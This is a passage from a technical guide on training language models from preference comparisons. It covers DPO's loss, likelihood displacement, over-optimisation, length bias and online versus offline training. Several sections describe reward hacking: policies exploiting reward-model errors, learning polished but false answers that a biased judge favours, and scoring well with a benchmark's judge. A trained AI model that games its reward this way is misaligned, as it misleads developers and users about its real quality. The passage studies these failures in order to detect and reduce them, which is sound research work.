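7. **Run short training trials.** Use several seeds and at least two starting models from different families, because the same repair can help one and harm another. Save checkpoints and compare the policies at their best points as well as at the end.
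8. **Read the new answers.** Count common openings and unusual words across unrelated prompts, and ask people or a language model to look for habits that are not on the list. Use a different model for this from the one that wrote any penalties.
9. **Keep the repair only if quality improves and the other features stay within the limits set in advance.** If a new fault appears, add it to the measurements and test the combined repair from the beginning, since a second penalty can undo the first or create a third problem. Repeat the trial whenever the reward model, starting model or mix of prompts changes.

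## Training on a fixed set of comparisons

The repairs in the previous section all act on a separate reward model, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use. A policy trained with DPO can still over-optimise, and its answers can still grow too long. Training can also make the preferred answers less likely, although most people expect the opposite.

### From the optimal policy to a training loss

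Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF. With its rescaling term Z(x) written out, the formula is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but the derivation removes it in three steps.

First, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

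Next, substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, this leaves

P(w preferred to l) = σ(β log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)))

Finally, DPO trains the policy as one would train a reward model, by minimising the average of −log P over the dataset. This average is the DPO loss.

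The quantity β log(π/π_ref), called the implicit reward, takes the place of the reward. The margin is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal weight. This weight is proportional to σ(−margin), so it shrinks as the policy comes to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

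### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the margin. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, each row of this table gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313.

| Change in preferred answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
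| +10 | 0 | 22,000 times as likely | Unchanged |
| +5 | −5 | 148 times as likely | 148 times less likely |
| 0 | −10 | Unchanged | 22,000 times less likely |
| −2 | −12 | 7 times less likely | 163,000 times less likely |

In the last row, the preferred answer is only about a seventh as likely as before, yet the loss has fallen just as far. Probabilities must sum to one, so other answers gain what these two lose. If the starting model gave the preferred answer 20 per cent of the time and the rejected one 10 per cent, about 27 percentage points move to answers that no rater compared. The exact wording of a long answer starts with a negligible probability, but the same parameters produce every answer, so a training step that makes one wording less likely tends to affect its paraphrases too.

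Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example with three possible answers. Two raters compare the first two answers and disagree about which is better. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability has the lowest possible loss. A policy that gives each of them 1 per cent of the time and the third answer 98 per cent of the time therefore fits the data as well as one that gives each of them half the time.

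RLHF's KL penalty would normally discourage such a large move to the third answer. DPO comes from the same objective, but in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO's loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the recorded answers. At that objective's optimum, every recorded answer loses at least 63 per cent of its probability if some unrecorded answer has an equal or higher reward. This condition is easy to meet because a dataset typically records only two of the many possible answers to each prompt. The proof shows what the loss permits, but the result of training also depends on the model and the optimiser.

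### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls while the loss improves. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Both kinds occurred when they trained models on a single question with a one-word answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of answering "Yes" fell from 99 per cent to a low of 3 per cent, but the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of answering "No" fell from 85 to 1 per cent, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

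This happens because each training step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that represent the preferred and rejected words. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share. The remaining difference can point towards an unrelated word, or towards one with the opposite meaning.

The same thing happened in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues had models write two answers to each unsafe request, labelled refusals as preferable to other answers, and trained the models on these preferences with DPO. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the requests, so much of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of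 another.

The team's measure of similarity, the CHES score, sums the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, then takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. When the team trained models on sets of 512 comparisons grouped by score, higher-scoring sets always produced more displacement. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict displacement. Training on only the 5 per cent of refusal comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less.

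This finding complicates the earlier advice to give raters pairs with matching length and format. Such pairs may still be safe, because the score depends on the model's internal representation and two answers in the same format can differ greatly in substance. But developers who use DPO should check the scores before training, using the length-adjusted version. The raw score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, so filtering out high-scoring pairs would mostly keep those in which the longer answer won.

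Training can also shift probability towards the outputs the model already favoured, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. Suppose a rejected answer has already diverged from the preferred one, and the policy gives four possible next words probabilities of 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent. The rejected answer uses the least likely word. Training lowers that word's score and raises the other words' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. One large step changes the probabilities to 80, 14, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The most likely word becomes more likely, while the second and third become less likely even though neither was the rejected word.

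The squeezing effect grows stronger as the rejected answer becomes less likely, and DPO keeps pushing that answer's probability down for a long time. With β = 0.1, the push is still more than half as strong as at the start when the rejected answer has become 22,000 times less likely and the preferred answer's probability hasn't changed. Squeezing may therefore add to the uniformity that raters' preference for familiar wording already encourages.

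Training can raise the preferred answer's probability, as intended, and still cause a problem. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), it also raised the probability of a third, unwanted answer that had been likely from the start.

### Whether the fall matters

Some fall in the probability of the preferred answers is normal. Developers usually fine-tune the starting model on these answers first, so the answers resemble its typical output. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) point out that the average of log(π/π_ref) over the preferred answers is then roughly the negative of a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, and declined only later.

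Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable. It is riskier when only a few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

Preventing displacement doesn't reliably produce a better model. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), two methods designed to prevent it scored about half as high as plain DPO on both alignment measures. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an added supervised term kept the preferred answers' implicit reward within about 0.07 of zero while the rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target. The same paper cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat the original after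 correction for multiple tests.

SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, multiplies β by π_ref/π separately for each answer, so the less likely an answer becomes, the more each further fall in its probability changes the margin. With β = 0.1 and the preferred answer's probability unchanged, SquaredPO reaches a loss of 0.313 when the rejected answer is only about 6 times less likely than under the reference model, whereas DPO needs a factor of 22,000. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries and reported less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance. Competitive performance is a modest result, which fits the other evidence that displacement is only part of what limits DPO.

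### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A DPO run has no reward model to exploit, and the policy generates nothing during training. Over-optimisation occurs anyway.

In a 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed margin and penalises overshooting it, while SLiC stops learning from a comparison once the margin is large enough. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

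With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak KL constraint, most runs performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest from its reference model, won least often and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model, when trained with IPO, declined little or not at all.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL, fitted these curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The rise and fall therefore resembles that of RLHF, but the fit doesn't show that the two have the same cause.

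Neither the loss nor accuracy on held-out comparisons helped find the peak win rate. Among DPO models of the same size, those that ranked recorded pairs more accurately did not write better summaries. Both measures are calculated on answers written by other models or people, whereas the win rate is based on the policy's own answers.

Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, so a figure near 50 per cent is uncertain by about six points in either direction. The models are also small and old by current standards. But the pattern appeared across methods and model sizes, and again with a Gemma 2 model trained on conversations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

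### Longer answers from a small bias

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that a slight difference in length between preferred and rejected answers can make the trained model's answers much longer. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data.

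To correct this, the team added a length penalty of α points per token to the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The only change is an extra term in the margin:

α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

With α = 0.01, or 1 point per 100 tokens, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5 to the margin. Predicting a 73 per cent chance of winning requires a margin of 1, so the policy has to supply only the remaining 0.5. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the policy has to supply 1.5. Training therefore changes the policy less when length could explain the preference and more when the shorter answer won.

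At the same β, the correction shortened answers considerably without a statistically clear change in win rate. But when answers were equally long, a corrected policy with a small β had a higher win rate than an uncorrected policy with a large β, by close to 20 per cent on conversations and 15 per cent on summaries. GPT-4, which tends to favour longer answers, judged the comparisons.

Park and colleagues also tracked one pair of training runs on HH-RLHF. With plain DPO, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at that point. The corrected run improved steadily over two passes. It finished with a higher win rate than the plain run, answers little more than half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL. Park and colleagues suggest that the plain DPO model first learned to write long answers and then failed to learn subtler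 features of good ones.

A test on the recorded answers would not have revealed the length bias, because the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on those answers. As with the length repairs to reward models, the bias appeared only on answers that the policies wrote themselves, where length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward.

The correction does not prevent over-optimisation in general. When Rafailov and colleagues used it on the Reddit summaries in 2024, win rates still rose and then fell as KL increased, and at low KL the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. They tested a range of KL budgets, which may explain why they saw a decline that Park and colleagues, with a single corrected run, did not. A later paper, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), gives extra length less weight in the likelihood itself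 and reports answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter and better performance, especially in reasoning.

### The same comparisons with and without a reward model

He, Guo and colleagues compared DPO and GRPO directly in *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, then trained it further with either DPO or GRPO, the latter using a reward model built from the same comparisons. GPT-5.2 judged the results against the fine-tuned starting model.

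With DPO, accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising as KL from the reference model increased, but the win rate peaked and then fell. With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. At the same low KL, however, DPO had the higher win rate. He and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits from learning directly from human choices, while reinforcement learning benefits from feedback on the policy's current outputs.

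A decline could still occur under GRPO, even though none was observed here. In separate runs with different KL weights, the policies trained online eventually agreed with human choices on held-out pairs less than half the time. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that those policies were exploiting the reward model. That interpretation should be treated with caution, because this kind of agreement was a poor guide to win rates in the DPO runs.

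The tuned versions of the methods were closer in performance. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with the standard deviation over three runs for HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback, the second dataset, has more varied instructions. Computing time is for HH-RLHF and includes training the reward model.

| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback win rate (length-controlled) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
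| DPO | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 68.7 | 18.7 |
| GRPO | 81.6 ± 1.9 | 73.3 | 30.6 |
| PPO | 80.9 ± 3.0 | 72.8 | 58.1 |

DPO led on one dataset and trailed on the other. In the HH-RLHF run used to measure computing time, its win rate peaked at 84.7 per cent and ended at 84.4, so a well-chosen β nearly eliminated the decline. The larger fall came from settings that let the policy move further from the reference model.

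The team's own method adds a small reward for the policy's new answers, using the implicit reward as the score. It won 87.8 per cent of comparisons on HH-RLHF, but the implicit reward was a weak measure of answer quality. Its rankings of two new answers to the same prompt matched GPT-5.2's 60 per cent of the time after a fifth of a pass through the data and 55 per cent at the end, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Part of the drop could reflect pairs becoming harder to tell apart. Giving the new answers more than three times the chosen weight eventually cut the win rate to 2.2 per cent.

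### Lucky wins and unlucky losses

Chance also introduces errors into a fixed dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater prefers an answer that is one point worse 27 per cent of the time, and if the pair is judged only once, that error goes uncorrected. If nine raters judge the pair independently, the majority picks the worse answer only about 6.5 per cent of the time.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two types of reward hacking that result when the data contain few examples of an answer. In Type I, a poor answer wins its few comparisons by luck, and training makes it common. In Type II, a good answer loses its few comparisons by luck, and training suppresses it, even if the starting model already gave it often.

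They prove that DPO, IPO and several other methods are vulnerable to both types of reward hacking, using problems with only three possible answers. For datasets of any size beyond two or three comparisons, there are cases where the trained policy falls short of the best one by more than 0.15 (Type I) or 0.1 (Type II), on a reward scale from 0 to 1, at least 10 per cent of the time. No choice of β prevents this for DPO.

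A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem because it measures distance from the reference model, not how much evidence supports an answer. An answer can be common in the reference model's output but rare in the data, especially when the comparisons came from other models. In the Type II cases, the starting model is already the best policy available, so any change to it is harmful. Adding a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred answers doesn't prevent Type II either, because the good answer is the rejected one in the comparison.

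Rashidinejad and Tian built these cases to make the methods fail, so the 10 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary training. Language models also generalise between prompts, so many correct labels on similar questions may outweigh one comparison won by chance. The risk is greatest for kinds of answer that appear only a few times in the whole dataset.

One remedy, POWER-DL, changes the objective so that training relies on answers the data covers well, and gradually adjusts doubtful labels until they stop affecting the policy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. It also maintained or improved scores on school mathematics problems, whereas DPO lowered them in some settings. Developers can get some of the same protection by collecting several judgements for rare kinds of answer.

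### The case for offline training

In He and colleagues' experiments, DPO took 61 per cent of GRPO's computing time and 32 per cent of PPO's. It also has fewer components that can fail. Small teams can use public comparisons without paying for new ones, although those comparisons become outdated as models and standards change. By early 2024, nine of the top ten models on a widely used open leaderboard had been trained with DPO, according to Park and colleagues.

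Training on a fixed set of comparisons is also fairly stable. On HH-RLHF, results varied less between repeated DPO runs than between PPO or GRPO runs. Because the dataset is complete before training starts, developers can inspect it, remove bad pairs and repeat the run exactly. With reinforcement learning, they cannot read the training answers in advance because the policy generates them during training.

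DPO learns from human choices without a reward model, which probably helps explain its good results at low KL. This advantage applies only to the kinds of answers that people compared, so DPO is best suited to modest changes, using comparisons that resemble what the starting model already writes. With larger changes, the policy writes answers that the data barely cover, and newly sampled answers become more valuable.

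### What to log

A growing margin between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers can be mistaken for success even when the policy is getting worse. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run with a model that handles images and text. The preferred answers' implicit reward rose briefly, then declined to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. The margin of 27 came almost entirely from making rejected answers less likely, which a chart of the margin alone would not have shown.

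| Measurement | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, plotted separately | Both fall while the margin grows | Generate new answers and see what has replaced the preferred ones |
| Win rate of newly generated answers, starting within the first tenth of a pass | It falls at two checks in a row | Return to the best saved version |
| KL divergence, measured on generated answers | It rises without a gain in win rate | Stop earlier or raise β |
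| Length of generated answers | Most are longer than the recorded answers | Add a length term and compare the two policies at equal length |
| Correlation between implicit reward and length | It is much stronger on generated answers than on recorded ones | Treat length as a likely cause of any gain in win rate |
| Refusals of unsafe requests, and accuracy on mathematics and factual questions | Any of them falls | Look for training pairs with two very similar answers |

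Developers should also log accuracy on held-out comparisons, because accuracy near 50 per cent means the policy has learned little about the preferences in the data. They should not use this accuracy to choose which version of the policy to keep.

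## Training on fresh answers from the current model

A fixed dataset resembles the policy's answers less and less as training goes on, so developers can have the policy write new answers during training. The DPO loss can use these just as well as recorded answers.

### How often to refresh the generator

Training on new answers uses two copies of the policy. One copy, the generator, writes several answers to each prompt. A reward model or an automatic check scores them, and a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one form a pair. DPO then updates the other copy on that pair, and the software periodically loads the updated weights into the generator.

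Whether training is online or offline depends on s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Training is fully online when s = 1, because the current policy writes every answer. If the model is never refreshed, the starting model writes every answer and training is offline. Anything in between is semi-online, such as a run of 1,500 updates with s = 10, which has about 150 refreshes.

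A larger s makes training easier to run because the generator can produce the answers for the next s updates in parallel, without waiting for each update to finish. This matters most for large models that generate text slowly. But some answers then come from a policy up to s updates out of date.

### Meta's comparison

In the Meta study *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues varied s while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests and mathematics. For the open-ended requests, they took 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and scored the answers with the same 8-billion-parameter reward model in every run. They then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt for DPO. For mathematics, they marked the answers automatically and used one right and one wrong answer for DPO. They also tested GRPO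 as a second online method.

The chat and mathematics columns below come from separately trained models. The chat column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, and the others give the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 27.3 | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
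| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | Unstable | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's gain in every column. Refreshing every ten updates achieved nearly all of it, and on mathematics even refreshing every 100 updates was enough. The small differences among the refreshed runs mean little, since refreshing every five updates scored below refreshing every ten and the reported errors do not cover repeated training runs.

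All the DPO chat runs used the same prompts, reward model, loss, KL weight and learning rate, so the 30-point gap between offline and online DPO comes from the age of the answers. The mathematics runs isolate this effect less well, because the semi-online and online versions also updated the reference model. GRPO used a smaller KL weight than DPO in both tasks, so its lower chat score is weak evidence against it.

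The offline runs here also differ from most offline training in practice. They trained on the starting model's answers, as judged by a reward model, whereas a typical public dataset contains other models' answers. Meta's result therefore doesn't contradict the Ultra-DPO experiments, in which offline DPO learned directly from human choices and matched online methods on one dataset.

How much the chat models improved for users is less clear, because a language model, GPT-4o, judged their answers. The online-trained model won 62.8 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 43.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. But the larger model led on Arena-Hard, by 56.4 to 50.4, which suggests that training partly taught the small model to write answers that score well with AlpacaEval's judge. Answers also grew longer during online and semi-online chat training, which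 Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's length bias. They used length-adjusted reward to choose which saved version to test, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, but neither step corrects for tone or confidence.

Online training on chat prompts alone also reduced accuracy in mathematics, from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent on MATH500 and from 23.7 to 15.0 per cent on AMC23. By contrast, Yin and colleagues found that chat training improved a Qwen model's mathematics, so developers cannot assume that either result will carry over to their own model. Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in each batch, each with its own kind of reward, prevented this decline. The mixed model scored 57.3 per cent on MATH500 and did slightly better on chat than the model trained only on chat.

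### Why fresh answers help

One explanation is coverage, meaning how often the source of the training answers produces the kinds of answer that the best policy would give. Suppose the starting model gives the best kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts. Only about 0.2 per cent of its pairs of answers will contain one, so training can rarely reward it. If early training raises the rate to 5 per cent, nearly 10 per cent of new pairs sampled from the updated model will contain one.

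*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argued from theory that online methods can succeed with poorer coverage than offline DPO needs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, went further by following coverage through training. In their model, each sufficiently large batch brings the policy closer to the best one, which makes the next batch more informative. If C measures how poorly the starting model covers good answers and ε is the remaining error, the number of comparisons needed grows as follows:

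Offline: C / ε²

Online: C × ln(1/ε)

Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes 100 times as many comparisons offline but only twice as many online. The offline figure is a worst case. The proof covers a simple class of policies and assumes that the labels for new answers match people's true preferences exactly, which a learned reward model cannot guarantee.

If coverage were the whole explanation, an offline run with the same answers as an online run should do equally well. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained 770-million-parameter policies both online and offline with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, and used an 11-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. On four datasets, online training won more often at the same KL divergence,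 even though the team had tuned the offline runs more thoroughly.

They then saved every pair from the online runs and trained new policies on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. In random order, the pairs were little better than the ordinary offline data on three datasets, though they came close to online performance on Chatbot Arena conversations. The pairs had the same coverage in either order, so coverage alone cannot explain the gap. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, which fits Meta's finding that slightly old answers work well. These results suggest that the policy learns most from a pair while it is still likely to write answers like the two in that pair.

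Better answers did not close the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues generated new answer pairs with their best online policies, labelled them with the gold model, and trained the starting model on them offline. The starting model improved only slightly, although the new answers were far better than those in the original dataset. Data closer to what the starting model already wrote helped more. A developer who buys comparisons between a much stronger model's answers may therefore gain less than the quality of those answers suggests.

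The need for fresh answers also depends on how far the policy has to move. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial length-based rewards in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Refreshing more often made PPO learn faster when the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, but made almost no difference when it favoured answers of about average length, which the starting model already wrote. The benefit was largest when the reward favoured short answers and the training comparisons also differed sharply in length from the starting model's answers. In a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model, fresher answers also led to higher scores.

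In those experiments, learning slowed with as few as four updates between refreshes, whereas Meta's mathematics training still worked with 100. The studies used different methods and learning rates, and the number of updates doesn't measure how much the policy changed between refreshes. In Meta's chat runs, 32 updates covered every prompt once, and 100 updates without a refresh made training unstable.

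### When a reward model learns more than a policy

A different explanation concerns the models themselves. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with RLHF when one of the models is too limited to represent what it should learn. They first assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which leaves only the models' limits:

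| | Reward model can represent true preferences | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

When only the policy is weak, RLHF can still learn the correct reward and then find the best policy the model can represent. DPO fits the comparisons, which may favour a different policy, and training on fresh answers doesn't necessarily fix this. When only the reward model is weak, DPO avoids the errors it would introduce because DPO doesn't use a reward model. If both are weak in the same way, offline DPO and RLHF perform equally, and online DPO can beat both.

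With limited data, a reward model is easier to learn than a DPO policy. The reward model only has to score a complete answer, while the policy must spread the same preference over every token, accounting for what is likely to follow. In an example with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues prove that when raters' preferences depend on only a few of the many features a model can detect, a reward model can be learned from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs. Their tests with GPT-2 models agreed with the theory. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only a small part of the reward model.

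This helps explain why published comparisons of RLHF and DPO disagree, but it can't explain the gap between offline and online DPO in Meta's chat runs, because the same reward model labelled the pairs for both. How far the policy had to move and how old the answers were explain that gap better. Tang and colleagues also found that larger policies did not close the gap between offline and online training.

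Their measurements also cast doubt on a common warning sign, low accuracy at ranking the original pairs. The online policies ranked less than half of the pairs correctly, fewer than the offline policies did, yet wrote better answers. He and colleagues took similarly low accuracy as a sign of reward hacking, but it may be a normal result of training on answers unlike the original pairs.

### What offline training can still achieve

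Fresh answers are expensive when each one requires work outside the model, as with research agents, which search the web over many steps before answering. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured about 350 dollars in search fees for 50 GRPO updates of an 8-billion-parameter agent, with each update taking 20 to 30 minutes.

OffSeeker is an agent trained without online reinforcement learning. It first learned from 33,000 successful searches by stronger models. It then attempted each task several times, a language model scored the attempts, and OffSeeker was trained with DPO on 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. The table compares it with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of similar size trained with online reinforcement learning.

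| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. This is a good result for a cheaper method, but it doesn't show that online training is unnecessary, because the two agents learned from different data. OffSeeker had most of its ability before DPO, which added between 1 and 3.9 points. Among other agents in the same study, online training raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH but barely changed DeepDive-9B. The cost comparison also excludes the live searches that produced OffSeeker's training data.

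The DPO pairs came from OffSeeker's own starting model, as in the offline runs in Meta's comparison. This probably helped. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter European model on pairs of its own answers and improved it in 10 of 14 test settings. Pairs written by another model gave smaller gains, but that model was smaller, so its answers may have been worse. On Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The researchers call this result only suggestive, since it covers one language and the online run had 16 answers per prompt to choose from instead of 64.

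Choosing offline pairs carefully also helps. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five public datasets with identical training settings in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. For one Llama model, the average score over 14 tests rose from 50.1 to 50.4 with HelpSteer and to 54.0 with TuluDPO. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The team then combined good prompts and clear preferences from all five datasets into UltraMix, which is 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on the main benchmarks.

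Some of the gap between offline and online training may therefore come from poor pairs that a developer could remove. How much is unknown, because Djuhera and colleagues compared offline datasets only with one another. Meta's offline runs also suggest that selecting better pairs would not close the whole gap, since training on pairs of the starting model's answers that differed widely in score still produced only half of the gain.

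### New answers with old judgements

Most online training scores the current model's new answers with a reward model that was trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Generating more answers therefore adds no information about what people want. For this reason, Tajwar and colleagues classify these methods as a form of offline learning, in which the policy learns from a model of the rater.

Sampling new answers from the current policy makes its habits more common in the training pairs, which helps if the reward model judges them correctly and does harm if it doesn't. Suppose the starting model gives a polished but false answer 2 per cent of the time, so that about 4 per cent of its pairs contain one. If the reward model favours such answers and training raises their share to 30 per cent, about half of the new pairs will contain one, and most of these will teach the policy to write more of them.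 If the reward model instead recognised that the answers were false, the same pairs would teach the policy to stop writing them. In an offline run, the share of pairs containing such an answer would stay at 4 per cent, so the policy would learn either the mistake or the correction more slowly.

Under the coverage theory, faster convergence helps when the labels follow true preferences, but with a biased reward model, the policy converges faster on the answers that model scores highly. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, under both online and offline training. Their learned judges also became less accurate as the online policy's answers moved away from the original comparisons.

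A model can pick up a stylistic habit even when the automatic check is correct. In Meta's mathematics runs, short answers were more often right at the start of training, so they were more often the preferred answer. When the reference model stayed fixed, some online DPO runs began producing extremely short answers, and performance on held-out problems fell. Updating the reference model together with the generator prevented this, and answers gradually grew longer.

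Cautious offline training may not prevent reward hacking in a later online stage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies held closer to the reference model during DPO later showed more reward hacking online. However, the study tested only three settings, and its measurements partly contradict its explanation. The more cautious policies began with almost the same variety in their word choices as the others, and they wrote answers closer to the reward model's training data, not further from it.

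To correct a faulty reward model, developers need to collect new judgements of the policy's current answers, from people or from a check that doesn't share the fault, and retrain the reward model on them. Semi-online training makes this practical because a refresh is a convenient time to collect these judgements.

### Choosing a method

The best starting point depends mostly on whether the judge will stay reliable as the answers change, and less on how much compute it takes to generate them.

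| Task | Source of verdicts | Budget | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or code | Automatic check | Enough to generate answers during training | Semi-online DPO or GRPO, with a watch on answer length |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model that agrees with people on the policy's recent answers | Enough to generate and score answers during training | Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 to 10 updates |
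| Open-ended chat | Existing human comparisons | Small | Offline DPO on filtered pairs that resemble the starting model's answers, stopped early |
| Open-ended chat | People who can label new answers | Moderate | Several rounds of DPO, with new pairs from the latest policy in each |
| Research agents and other tasks with slow or paid tools | Language model or check that scores whole attempts | Small | Supervised fine-tuning, then offline DPO on the model's own attempts |
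| General assistant that must also reason well | Automatic check where possible, reward model elsewhere | Large | Online or semi-online training with both kinds of prompt in each batch |

Before a semi-online run, developers can do a short trial with s = 1 and s = 10 to see whether the cheaper setting, s = 10, lowers quality on their own task. They should compare the two policies at similar KL and with a judge other than the reward model, because the policy trained on fresher answers may score higher only because it learned to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. If quality falls as the reward rises, refreshing more often will probably lower it further, and the money is better spent on new judgements.

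## Keeping up with new tasks and changing standards

New preference judgements are expensive, so developers need to know when old ones are no longer useful. Judgements can go out of date because people's standards change, the policy writes different answers, or users bring different tasks. Each cause needs its own test, since a fix for one may not help with the others.

### Do people become harder to please?

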